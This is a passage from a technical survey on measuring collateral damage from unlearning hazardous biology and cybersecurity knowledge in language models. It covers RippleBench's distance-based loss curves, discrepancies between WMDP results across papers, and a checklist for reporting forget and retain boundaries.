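3. **Match each held-out hazard set with benign questions.** Similar vocabulary and difficulty help to show whether the method has simply disabled the subject.
4. **Set aside independent facts to test for erasure.** Try the division first on a model that never learned the subject, such as one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models. If training on some of the facts improves its score on the others, the facts aren't independent enough.
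5. **Test for rebuilding with harmless knowledge.** Remove a conclusion, keep the facts that support it, and ask questions that require combining them. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* provides six logical forms for such questions, including working backwards from a consequence and ruling out alternatives. For models that write out their reasoning, score that too.
6. **Compare the losses.** Divide the share of above-chance accuracy lost on the held-out questions by the share lost on questions that the corpus covers. A result near 1 means that the loss spread fully, and a result near 0 means that it stayed within the corpus. Use several models and methods, including some that forget only partly.
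7. **Save some questions for later.** Barez and colleagues expect developers to revise what they remove as they discover new ways for a hazardous capability to appear. Once a developer has used a held-out set to improve the corpus, it no longer gives an independent test, so each round needs questions that nobody has used before.

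## Measuring damage at increasing distance from the removed knowledge

If forgetting can spread to dangerous facts that the forget corpus leaves out, it can also spread to harmless ones. Most experiments can't show how far it spreads, because they report only one score for hazardous knowledge and one for a general exam such as MMLU. General virology, immunology and medicine fall between what these two tests cover, and each score can be about the same whether the model has lost most of this knowledge or almost none.

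Some experiments also score knowledge at an intermediate distance from the target. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) averages accuracy over the MMLU subjects adjacent to the target. With its method, WMDP biology accuracy fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while accuracy on the adjacent subjects fell only from 64.9% to 63.9%. Scoring adjacent subjects is better than relying on all of MMLU, but a single average can't show where the damage starts or how quickly it fades with distance.

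### From two scores to a curve

Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, replaced the two scores with a curve. Their paper, first posted in December 2025, builds the curve from three definitions. The knowledge-delta is the change in a model's score on a concept c:

$$\Delta(c)=U(\theta,c)-U(\theta',c)$$

U is a score such as accuracy, θ is the original model and θ′ is the unlearned one, so a positive value is a loss. The semantic distance d(c, c′) is any non-negative number for how far apart two concepts are. It doesn't have to be symmetric, so influenza can be closer to pneumonia than pneumonia is to influenza. The ripple effect at distance x is the average loss over the set K_x of all concepts at that distance from the target:

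$$R(x)=\frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{c'\in K_x}\Delta(c')$$

Here is an example with invented scores for two methods that remove the same topic:

| Distance | Before | After method A | Loss | After method B | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 45% | 30 | 61% | 14 |
| 50 | 74% | 66% | 8 | 61% | 13 |
| 500 | 76% | 75% | 1 | 64% | 12 |

Each row averages several topics. At distance 50, method A might have lowered the model's score by 12 points on one topic and 4 on another. Averaged over the three distances, both methods lowered the score by 13 points, so that average alone can't distinguish them. The curves show that method A did most of its damage close to the target, while method B did about the same damage at every distance.

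### How RippleBench builds its questions

Rinberg and colleagues applied the definitions to WMDP biology in four steps:

1. **Extract topics.** The language model Claude Sonnet 4 named the Wikipedia-style topic that each of the 1,273 WMDP questions tests. This gave 584 different seed topics.
2. **Find neighbours.** A search system called WikiRAG compared each seed topic with the whole of English Wikipedia, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent an article's meaning), and returned the 1,000 closest articles. An article's rank in this list is its distance.
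3. **Write questions.** Claude extracted five to ten facts from each article and turned them into five questions with four choices each.
4. **Score the models.** The team tested the original and unlearned models on every question and averaged the results at each rank.

The result is 352,961 unique questions on 70,706 topics, with roughly 2,700 questions at each of 999 distances. For the seed topic "Influenza B virus", the ranks look like this:

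| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Over 500 | Berkeley DB (database software), lists of films |

Because the 584 seed topics have overlapping neighbours, each question appears at nearly eight distances on average. An article on a virus could be at rank 3 for one seed topic and rank 700 for another, and Rinberg and colleagues count its loss at both. They chose this for simplicity, but it probably flattens the curve, since damage near one removed topic also counts as damage far from another. They mention the option of counting each article only at its smallest distance, which would give a cleaner estimate of how far the damage extends.

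### What the human checks cover

Rinberg and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check each stage. Most WMDP topics are too specialized for such workers, so the team used only questions that Claude had classified as easy. They also ran the same pipeline on 100 school topics, such as photosynthesis and the Second World War. The table gives the share of correct responses:

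| Task | WMDP topics | School topics |
|---|---|---|
| Choose which of two topics is closer to a third | 61.7% | 43.1% |
| Answer a generated question with the facts shown | 75.8% | 71.0% |
| Answer a generated question without the facts | 47.6% | 46.3% |
| Match an article to its topic, from four options | 85.2% | 90.1% |
| Match a question to its seed topic, from four options | 95.8% | 84.6% |

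The ranking scores are low partly because workers could answer "equally related" or "I don't know". Workers agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time when one topic was in the top ten and the other was distant, but no more often than chance when both were distant. The ranks are therefore meaningful only in wide bands, which are too coarse to distinguish rank 400 from rank 600.

Showing workers the facts raised their accuracy by about 25 points or more, so the questions depend on the facts. But workers still got about a quarter of the questions wrong with the facts in front of them. Some workers were probably careless, since they were paid five cents a task, and some questions may be faulty. The check left out the harder WMDP questions, so it gives little evidence about the specialist material closest to the hazard.

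The correct answers are also unevenly spread over the four letters. B or C is correct in 82% of the questions, and a model that always chose C would score 44.1%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect measured losses, because both models answer the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change the model's bias toward particular letters. A model that always answered D after unlearning would score 8.1%, so two equally damaged models could have very different measured losses depending on which letter they chose.

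### How the losses change with distance

The team tested eight unlearning methods, using Llama 3 8B models that Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, had released. Four of the methods are new here. RMU+LAT adds simulated attacks on the model's activations to RMU. RepNoise pushes activations on harmful text towards random noise, and TAR prepares the model to resist later retraining. PB&J removes the activation directions associated with the target. The table combines Che and colleagues' scores for the best version of each model with the shape of its curve on RippleBench. MT-Bench grades written answers to open-ended questions:

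| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Loss on RippleBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 64% | 7.8 | – |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 52% | 1.3 | Large at every distance |
| TAR | 28% | 54% | 1.2 | Large at every distance |
| RMU | 26% | 59% | 6.8 | Shrinks with distance |
| RepNoise | 29% | 59% | 7.1 | Shrinks with distance |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 | Shrinks smoothly |
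| RMU+LAT | 32% | 60% | 7.1 | Moderate nearby, then shrinks |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 61% | 7.6 | Moderate nearby, almost none far away |
| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 7.8 | Moderate nearby, almost none far away |

Gradient difference and TAR reduced accuracy by more than 25% at distance 1. Every method did less damage at greater distances, but some loss was still visible beyond rank 50.

The two flattest curves, from gradient difference and TAR, are poor evidence of entanglement because those models would probably do badly on questions about any subject. Che and colleagues found that these models often struggled to write fluently, and their MT-Bench scores are close to the minimum of 1. Circuit breaking lowered WMDP accuracy about as far as gradient difference did but barely affected distant topics, so most of the distant damage from gradient difference was avoidable.

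The curve also changes during training. Rinberg and colleagues tested eight evenly spaced checkpoints for each method. RMU's accuracy fell steadily, while ELM's fell sharply at first and then partly recovered. An early ELM checkpoint would therefore have made nearby knowledge look more entangled than a later one. At distances of 1, 50 and 500, methods that removed more knowledge near the target also did more damage further away.

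### Does the curve belong to the method or the model?

Rinberg and colleagues repeated the ELM test on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and a compressed version of Yi-34B. The loss curves were nearly identical to Llama's, which suggests that the curve depends on the method rather than the model. That would help anyone who wants to test a method on a small model first. But the evidence is mostly about ELM, since the paper lists RMU runs on only two of the four model families. All the runs also removed the same subject and used the same questions, so some of the similarity could come from the questions.

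Another experiment found large differences in damage between models. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, sorted Wikipedia passages into ten groups by meaning and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each group. They removed each set from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with three methods. To measure damage, they divided the model's perplexity after removal by its perplexity before, on the forget set, on other passages in the same group, and on the other nine groups. Under gradient ascent, perplexity on the forget set rose 5.2-fold for Llama but 12.9-fold for Qwen. Averaged over the forget sets, damage was greatest on the forget set and least on the other nine groups for every combination of model and method, so the decline in damage with distance seems more consistent across models than the amount of damage.

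Su and colleagues also checked one combination, Llama with gradient ascent, using multiple-choice questions:

| Passages | Perplexity ratio | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Same group | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other groups | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Both measures fall with distance, but at different rates. To compare runs that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues take the logarithm of each perplexity ratio r, then divide the result for an evaluation set e by the result for the forget set f:

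$$\rho=\frac{\log r_e}{\log r_f}$$

A value near 0 means that the damage stayed in the forget set, and 1 means that it was the same everywhere. Using the average perplexity increases in the table, the ratio is 0.78 for the same group and 0.52 for the other groups. Using accuracy losses, it is only 0.39 and 0.31. A model can become worse at predicting the wording of an article and still choose the right answer to a question about it. Two studies could therefore report different amounts of entanglement just because one measured perplexity on text and the other measured accuracy on questions.

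Gradient ascent also has no retain loss, so the damage to distant groups may be general deterioration that a retain corpus would have prevented.

### The gap beside the WMDP questions

On RippleBench, most of the unlearned models scored far higher on the seed topics and their closest neighbours than on WMDP itself. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that the methods suppress specific examples and leave the underlying concepts mostly intact, so WMDP scores overstate forgetting. An earlier draft of *RippleBench*, with a smaller set of questions, makes a stronger claim. It describes a sharp break, with forgetting that depends more on whether a topic belongs to WMDP than on any continuous distance.

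Che and colleagues trained every method on 1,600 passages from the corpus of research papers, each at most 512 tokens long. They did not train on the WMDP questions, although the paper suggests otherwise by calling those questions the exact items that the models forgot. So few passages are unlikely to contain the answers to most of the questions, yet accuracy on the questions fell almost to chance, so the forgetting had probably already spread well beyond the training text.

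A better version of the argument is that forgetting spread to expert questions based on similar papers but not to encyclopedia knowledge of the same topics. Even so, much of the gap could come from differences between the two sets of questions:

- **What they ask.** A WMDP question about a dangerous property of a pathogen leads to the pathogen's Wikipedia article, and most facts in that article are harmless. Li and colleagues wanted models to keep basic science, so a small loss on these questions may be a success.
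- **How hard they are.** WMDP questions are mostly at expert level. Knowledge that appears in a widely copied encyclopedia is probably more firmly established in the model and harder to remove.
- **What the retain corpus protected.** All eight methods used WikiText, so training held the model steady on Wikipedia articles, the same kind of text that RippleBench draws its facts from.
- **What guessing earns.** A model with a habit of choosing C would get 44% on RippleBench. The uneven answer letters matter most here, because the gap compares raw accuracy on two different tests.

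Human checks by Rinberg and colleagues found that question quality didn't decline with distance, which they argue rules out a fault in the benchmark. But the checks compared generated questions only with each other, so they can't explain a gap between generated questions and WMDP's. The gap is also much smaller when the team plots the same results against embedding similarity instead of rank, because ranks stretch out small differences among the closest articles.

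An experimenter could test the explanations by running the same question generator on the forget corpus. If an unlearned model did as badly on these questions as on WMDP, the gap would come from the knowledge being tested. If it did as well as on the Wikipedia questions, the gap would come from how the questions are written. The generated questions would have to stay private, and the correct answers in each set should be spread evenly over the four letters.

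### Ways to measure distance, and how each misleads

**Embedding distance** measures how similar two texts are in meaning. It is quick to compute and works for any subject, but damage doesn't spread only through similarity in meaning. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, for example, training on the simpler data with any method except JensUn++ made the model answer the question about the Challenger car incorrectly or with gibberish.

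Su and colleagues tested how well embedding distance predicts damage. They trained one predictor on measures of the distance between the average embeddings of the two sets, and another on 80 features that also included text length and variety of vocabulary. These are the rank correlations between predicted and actual damage on Llama, where 1 would be a perfect ordering:

| Unlearning method | Embedding distance only | All features |
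|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Negative preference optimization | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| UNDIAL | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Distance was the strongest single feature, but it left much of the variation unexplained. Forget sets with long, similar documents tended to do more damage. The absolute values are uncertain because the paper also reports correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL on what seems to be the same test. RMU was not among the methods tested, so the predictor may not work for it.

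The measured distance also depends on the choice of embedding. *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026), which removes people's identities from image generators, computes its score twice, once comparing images by their general content, including backgrounds, and once comparing only faces. Two people can be close by one measure but far apart by the other. A similar problem could arise in biology, where two viruses might have similar structures but cause very different diseases.

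**Retrieval rank** guarantees the same number of topics at every distance, but the meaning of a rank depends on how much has been written about the subject. Rinberg and colleagues note that an article at rank 400 for influenza may still be closely related to it, while an article at rank 50 for the Hadza people of Tanzania may already be off the subject. Rank is also affected by the search system's mistakes. The closest article to Agent Orange, a herbicide the US military used in Vietnam, is an album of the same name, and the sixth closest is about blood oranges. Such surprising matches were rare in the team's manual review, at under 1%.

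**Distance in a knowledge graph** is the number of links between two things in a network of facts, where "Arthur is Ron's father" is one link. The links are explicit, so a person can check them. But *PrivUn* (2026), which studies removing personal data, found that damage to other people's data did not follow explicit relationships such as social networks, so forgetting one person can affect a stranger's data more than a friend's.

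*GONE* (2026) gives more mixed evidence. Its method protects the target's neighbours in the graph during training. When the experimenters replaced 80% of these neighbours with random entities more than five links away, the score for keeping other knowledge was 0.894, against 0.882 with the real neighbours. The paper presents this as robustness, but the result also suggests that the graph hadn't identified the facts most in need of protection. The links still mattered, because the swap let forgetting spread further along chains of connected facts.

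Another approach measures distance using the model's own activations. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) looks for damage on harmless inputs that the model represents in nearly the same way as the forget set. This measure should better match how damage spreads, since methods like RMU act on those representations. But every model has its own distances, so curves from two models would have different horizontal axes.

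For hazardous knowledge, it would be sensible to plot the same losses against two measures of distance and treat only the features that appear in both plots as findings. Damage to benign knowledge that shares words with the forget set needs separate tests. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to write harmless questions around keywords from the forget set, so a passage containing the word "mix" might lead to a question about mixing ingredients in cooking. Such questions can catch damage that a distance based on meaning would place far from the target or miss altogether.

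An average at each distance can also hide which subjects were damaged. Su and colleagues arranged their results in a grid, with the ten groups as targets along one side and as evaluation sets along the other. Unlearning some targets caused damage across many groups, and some groups were more vulnerable than others. A grid like this needs no measure of distance, but it requires at least one unlearning run per target.

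### What shape to aim for

Rinberg and colleagues say that the loss should be large near the target and small far from it, but they deliberately leave open the ideal shape of the curve in between. They suspect that a perfectly flat curve would be bad for biology, because it would mean too little forgetting near the hazard and too much elsewhere.

Unlearning probably should not damage everything near the target. The symptoms of a dangerous virus and the history of its vaccine are closely related to the hazard, but a model should keep both. Wang and colleagues account for this by excluding from their preservation score any nearby fact that would help to rebuild the target. Because two facts at the same distance can need opposite treatment, a curve that averages them cannot show whether the model kept the benign one and forgot the hazardous one.

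The solution is to draw separate curves for hazardous and benign topics, each showing the loss at increasing distance. Experts would first label each nearby topic as one to remove or one to keep, without seeing any model's scores. The loss should be high wherever hazardous topics occur and close to zero on benign topics, even at distance 1. On benign topics, a smooth downward slope is collateral damage that fades with distance, though it may look natural when all topics share a single curve.

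In practice, no method keeps the second curve at zero, so someone has to decide how much loss is acceptable and where. The experimenter usually makes this decision by choosing a retain weight and a checkpoint, often without stating it. But the acceptable loss depends on how the model will be used. A company with a public chatbot might accept some loss of expert virology knowledge if approved researchers could still use the original model, whereas a hospital might not accept it in a model that helps doctors diagnose infections.

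Biosecurity experts are the right people to judge which topics are dangerous, but they have no special authority on how much virology a doctor needs. People who depend on the neighbouring knowledge, such as clinicians, vaccine researchers and network defenders, should help decide how much of it can be lost. They should do so before training, because once the damage curves are available, it is tempting to choose limits that the preferred method already meets.

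## Comparing results across studies and reporting the boundary

Anyone choosing an unlearning method will want to compare the damage that different papers report. Many papers give "results on WMDP", but their experiments differ. They all score models on the WMDP questions, but the forget and retain sets vary, and some papers don't clearly identify which ones they used.

### Different experiments on the same questions

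Li and colleagues trained on research papers and GitHub passages, used WikiText as the retain corpus, and reserved MMLU for scoring. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, describe the same arrangement for their WMDP runs. It is unclear whether WikiText was their only retain corpus, because their general description of retain data also mentions "benign academic texts" for WMDP, while their description of the experiment mentions only WikiText.

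Three papers with the same first author describe MMLU as WMDP's retain set. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says the retain set "comes from MMLU", and *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *UnlearningSoup* describe the benchmark in much the same way. All three use MMLU accuracy as the retain score. It is unclear whether the models were also trained on MMLU, because the papers' benchmark descriptions and training settings don't specify the text used for the retain loss. Those passages don't specify a forget corpus either.

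These runs may closely resemble those of Li and colleagues if they used MMLU only for scoring. But if the models also trained on MMLU questions, that training could have raised the retain score and masked damage from unlearning. This is plausible, since *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* trained on MMLU's auxiliary questions.

*Where, What, and How to Forget* uses the WMDP questions themselves for the intervention. Its method, LOCUS, randomly splits each subject's questions, using 20% to find the parts of the model that matter most for hazardous answers, 30% to find the relevant directions in the activations, 30% to train the forgetting, and 20% for scoring. This is much better than training and scoring on the same questions, but with a random split, a question used for scoring can come from the same research paper as one used for the intervention.

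The table covers these papers and two from earlier sections:

| Study | Forget data | Retain data | Retain questions | Trained on MMLU? | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WMDP corpora | WikiText | MMLU and its near-domain subjects | No | Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B, Mixtral-8x7B |
| Zhu and colleagues | WMDP corpora, or generated and filtered text | WikiText | MMLU, GSM8K, TriviaQA | No | Mistral-7B, Llama 3 8B |
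| *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* | Questions and answers written from the WMDP corpora | Half near-domain questions and answers, half WikiText | 40% sample of MMLU | No | Gemma 2 2B |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | WMDP corpora | WikiText | MMLU | No | Phi-1.5B, Zephyr-7B, Llama 3 8B, Yi-34B |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Unclear | "MMLU" | MMLU | Unclear | Zephyr-7B |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | Unclear | "MMLU" | MMLU | Unclear | Zephyr-7B |
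| *UnlearningSoup* | Unclear | "MMLU" | MMLU | Unclear | Zephyr-7B |
| *Where, What, and How to Forget* | 80% of the WMDP questions | Two sets of 2,048 benign examples, source not given | MMLU and four other general tests | No | Qwen3-8B, Gemma 3 4B, Phi-4-mini |

Li and colleagues' scores on Zephyr and Yi can reasonably be compared with those of Wang, Liu and colleagues, since both teams name the same corpora and models. Zhu and colleagues' runs with the expert corpora belong in the same group but use other models, so only the share of above-chance accuracy lost is worth comparing. The three papers that name MMLU can be compared with one another, with some care over settings. Comparing them with the first group requires knowing what text was used for training.

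The LOCUS scores aren't comparable with any of the others, because training on questions directly exposes a method to the test's format and style, while training on research papers doesn't. The scoring sets are also small, with about 255 questions in biology, 397 in cybersecurity and 82 in chemistry. On Qwen3-8B, LOCUS lowered chemistry accuracy to 38.9% and gradient ascent to 39.6%, a difference of less than one question. The paper reports a spread of about one point across repeated runs, but with only 82 questions, the margin of error from the choice of questions is about 11 points either way.

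### Retain data that do different jobs

Two papers can use the same retain text for different purposes. RMU computes a loss on WikiText that competes with forgetting throughout training. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead use retain text to decide which changes to the model to allow.

Their method inserts a small matrix after certain layers and changes only that matrix. Let H_R hold the model's activations on the retain text, one column per token. The method finds directions in which these activations are very weak and restricts the change E to those directions, which guarantees:

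$$\|E\,H_R\|_F \le \sqrt{\gamma}\;\|E\|_F$$

The left side is the total effect of the change on the retain activations at that layer, and the experimenter sets the threshold γ. A lower threshold protects the retain text better but leaves fewer directions available for forgetting.

The guarantee covers only the activations in H_R. With WikiText as the retain corpus, the bound protects virology only if it uses the same directions as ordinary encyclopedia text. On Zephyr, the method still lowered the MMLU score from 60.8% to 48.7%. A weak retain corpus could therefore hurt this method differently from RMU, and a ranking of the two on one corpus may not hold on another.

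LOCUS also uses its benign examples to choose permitted directions. For many of the hazardous questions, it creates a benign counterpart that keeps the topic and changes the purpose. These pairs are close to what a near-domain test needs, but LOCUS uses them to locate hazardous knowledge and measures utility with five general tests. Its utility score averages each test's result as a percentage of the original result, without correcting for guessing. A model that fell from 58% to chance (25%) on MMLU would therefore count as retaining 43% of its original performance on that test.

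### One method, one model, three answers

RMU on Zephyr-7B is the most common WMDP baseline, so it gives a useful check on how well results agree:

| Study | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Above-chance MMLU accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 3% |
| Yang, Yu and colleagues | 64.6% → 25.6% | 39.2% → 28.8% | 58.5% → 49.4% | 27% |
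| Wang, Liu and colleagues | 64.5% → 40.9% | 44.5% → 30.4% | 60.8% → 42.4% | 51% |

The last run removed the least biology knowledge and lowered the MMLU score the most. A reader would conclude from that row alone that hazardous knowledge is deeply entangled with general knowledge, and from the first row alone that the two are barely entangled.

Differences in settings are the most likely cause of the gap. Yang, Yu and colleagues searched their own grid of layers and scaling factors, whereas Wang, Liu and colleagues report using published settings for baselines where these were available. The choice of retain corpus doesn't obviously explain the gap, because Li and colleagues and Wang, Liu and colleagues both name WikiText. Chance doesn't explain it well either, because Yang, Yu and colleagues' MMLU score varied by only about 2.4 points across three random seeds, while their result is 7.7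 points below that of Li and colleagues.

The MMLU scores may cover different subjects. Wang, Liu and colleagues describe theirs as "focusing on topics similar to biosecurity and cybersecurity". If they averaged only those subjects, a large drop would be less surprising, since RMU is known to hurt performance on them. Zephyr's higher starting score in their table is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

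Checking scores from before unlearning can reveal problems before anyone compares methods. Zephyr is a public model and the questions are fixed, so its original score should barely change between papers. Yang, Yu and colleagues report an original cybersecurity score of 39.2%, about five points (roughly 100 questions) below the others. Unlearning can't explain this difference, so it must come from something like the prompt format, the scoring software or the version of the questions.

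Another starting score looks like a mistake. Wang, Liu and colleagues list Llama 3 8B at 47.2% in biology and 70.8% in cybersecurity before unlearning, but other papers report nearly the same two numbers the other way round. By the printed scores, RMU had almost no effect on biology, lowering it from 47.2% to 46.9%. If the starting scores were switched, RMU lowered biology substantially, from 70.8% to 46.9%.

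Their result for Yi-34B is harder to explain. RMU removed 84% of the model's above-chance accuracy in cybersecurity, the same as in Li and colleagues' run, but only 48% in biology, where Li and colleagues removed 89%. The results differ only in biology, which suggests that the cause is either the biology data or the way the two subjects were combined in training, but the scores alone can't show which.

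Even an "average WMDP score" has several definitions. Wang, Liu and colleagues average the biology and cybersecurity scores. LOCUS also includes chemistry, which Li and colleagues chose not to remove from their model. After Li and colleagues' RMU run, the same Zephyr model would score 29.7% by the first definition and 35.1% by the second.

*UnlearningSoup* gives two formulas for its combined score, a harmonic mean in the main text and a root mean square in the appendix. Its published combined scores for two methods match the root mean square of the separate scores in *Distinguishable Deletion*, so the appendix is probably right. Reporting each subject's score separately would avoid this ambiguity.

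### How tuning changes a ranking

The amount of tuning also affects which method appears to do the least damage. *UnlearningSoup* examined unlearning runs on TOFU and found that the training loss kept changing in one direction while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse. An experimenter who watches only the loss therefore can't tell when to stop. Settings that worked well for one model or dataset often failed on another.

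The proposed remedy is to average the original model's weights with those of two unlearned models, searching for the mixture with the best scores. With Llama 3.2 3B and 20 TOFU authors to forget, this raised gradient difference's combined score from 5.6 to 7.8 out of 10. Applying the remedy to all seven methods moved gradient difference from last place to fourth.

Moving partway back towards the original model mostly corrects for removing too much. So gradient difference ranked poorly at least partly because of where its runs stopped, rather than how well it can separate the two sets. Comparing methods at equal forgetting would have revealed some of this without the averaging.

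Feng and colleagues go further and call existing evaluations inconclusive. Thaker, Hu and colleagues showed that small changes to the questions can reverse a good result. Both criticisms apply even if two papers use the same data.

### Shared code and shared models

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) is the most substantial attempt at a common framework. It describes unlearning research as fragmented and puts methods, benchmarks and metrics into one codebase. The NeurIPS version has 13 unlearning methods and 16 evaluations, covers TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, and supports analysis of more than 450 publicly released models.

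The project also tests the metrics themselves, so researchers can discard those that don't reliably track knowledge. Extraction strength was one of the metrics that did well. It measures how little of an answer a model needs to see before it can complete the rest. A model that needs only the first word has memorized the answer much better than one that needs every word but the last.

Shared code removes accidental differences in how people implement a method or calculate a score, but results still depend on tuning. SimNPO came first in the *OpenUnlearning* project's own comparison on TOFU, though according to its presentation, rankings varied greatly with experimental design. *UnlearningSoup* used the same code for most of its methods and ranked SimNPO fifth of seven on Llama 3.2 3B, although it combined the metrics differently and included some newer methods.

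Shared code doesn't make a paper's boundary clear either. *Distinguishable Deletion* and *UnlearningSoup* both build on OpenUnlearning, but readers can't tell from their descriptions which text was used to preserve the model's benign knowledge. A one-line link to the exact configuration file would fix this.

Releasing unlearned models may help even more than releasing code. An unlearned model reflects every choice made in producing it, including any the paper omits, and other researchers can test it later with better questions. RippleBench, for example, measured damage to knowledge close to the hazardous topic in models that Che and colleagues had already published. Releasing the original model's answers to each question would also help, because readers could immediately check whether two teams had started from the same baseline.

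### Should there be one standard?

The RMU results are a good argument for a standard. Collateral damage was 3% in one result and 51% in another, and nobody can trace such a large difference to a cause when the model, questions, settings and data may all have changed. Li and colleagues made their benchmark public for a similar reason. With a fixed pair of corpora and a fixed set of near-domain questions, researchers could at least tell whether a new method beats an old one on the same task.

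Researchers can also tune their methods to a fixed public test set, even in good faith. *UnlearningSoup* uses its full WMDP and MMLU evaluation to search for the best mixture of models, then reports the same kind of score as its result, with no separate set of questions for the search. For NPO, this lowered the combined WMDP score from 28.6% to 27.4% and raised MMLU from 50.1% to 51.2%. Some of these small gains could come from choosing the best of several mixtures on the test questions. Each later paper that tunes on WMDP adds to the problem.

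A second objection is that a public standard can't include all the hazardous knowledge, so a method could meet the standard by removing only the proxy knowledge. A standard would also preserve existing flaws. If it had adopted WMDP's original biology questions, papers would still have to report scores on a test where always choosing the longest answer gets 46%.

Keeping some questions private would reduce both problems. A trusted organization could hold them, run submitted models on them and publish only the scores. This would make tuning harder and allow more sensitive questions, though other researchers would have to trust questions they couldn't inspect. The organization would also need to limit how often each team submits, because teams can gradually learn what works from repeated scores.

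The strongest objection to a standard retain set is that the right boundary between hazardous and benign knowledge depends on who uses the model, so no single set suits everyone. If a standard specified one, its boundary would become the technical default, even though where to draw it should be decided with particular users in mind.

These objections apply more to a single official boundary than to a common reference run. Every paper could run RMU on the same public model with the released WMDP corpora, WikiText and fixed settings, and then add forget and retain sets that suit its own purpose. If the reference run gives an MMLU score far from the published one, readers know that the setup differs before they look at the new method. RMU takes only minutes to train on Zephyr, so the reference run would add little work.

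### A reporting list

A paper can make its boundary clear by reporting eight things:

1. **Sources.** Name the forget and retain texts, their versions and the passages that training actually used.
2. **Filters.** Give the search terms, the rating instructions and the cut-off, with the error rate on a hand-labelled sample.
3. **Exclusion rules.** State what the team kept out of each set, and why.
4. **Overlap check.** Report how much the two corpora share, and whether either contains the scoring questions.
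5. **Coverage audit.** Estimate the share of forget questions whose answers are in the forget corpus.
6. **Held-out topics.** List the hazardous topics that played no part in training, with their scores.
7. **Near and far retain scores.** Report neighbouring subjects separately from general knowledge, at a stated level of forgetting.
8. **Starting scores.** Give every score before unlearning, along with the chance level and the score from the answer choices alone.

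Along with the list, the team should report the training settings, how many it tried, and which questions it used to choose among them. It should also name the intended users, since their needs determine which losses of benign knowledge are acceptable.

Some of this information is sensitive. A team that can't publish a hazardous corpus can still publish its size, categories, labels and cryptographic hash. The hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if the text changes. Two teams with access to the corpus could then confirm that they had used the same version without showing it to anyone else.

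Here is the list for Li and colleagues' experiment with RMU on Zephyr-7B:

| Item | What the WMDP paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Papers from PubMed and passages from GitHub to forget, WikiText to retain | Which papers support which questions |
| Filters | Search terms and a minimum rating of 9 out of 10 for cybersecurity | A filter for harmless passages within the biology papers |
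| Exclusion rules | Keywords that kept WMDP topics out of the unused biology retain corpus | A similar rule for WikiText, which the run used |
| Overlap check | Removal of forget papers from the unused biology retain corpus | A comparison of WikiText with the forget corpora |
| Coverage audit | None | The share of questions that each corpus answers |
| Held-out topics | Chemistry, at 45.8% before and after, and 122 withheld biology questions | A biology or cybersecurity subtopic kept out of the forget corpus |
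| Near retain scores | Virology, 52.4% → 25.9%; computer security, 65.0% → 45.0%; two other subjects | The same scores after training with near-domain text |
| Far retain scores | MMLU, 58.1% → 57.1% | – |
| Starting scores | Biology, 63.7%; cybersecurity, 44.0% | Scores from the answer choices alone |

The paper's reporting is good by the standards of the field. It includes the near-domain losses that many later papers omit, even though these losses make its own method look worse. The most important gap is a run with near-domain retain text. Other researchers can fill that gap and most of the others because the corpora and the public questions are available, but only Li and colleagues can say which paper each question came from.
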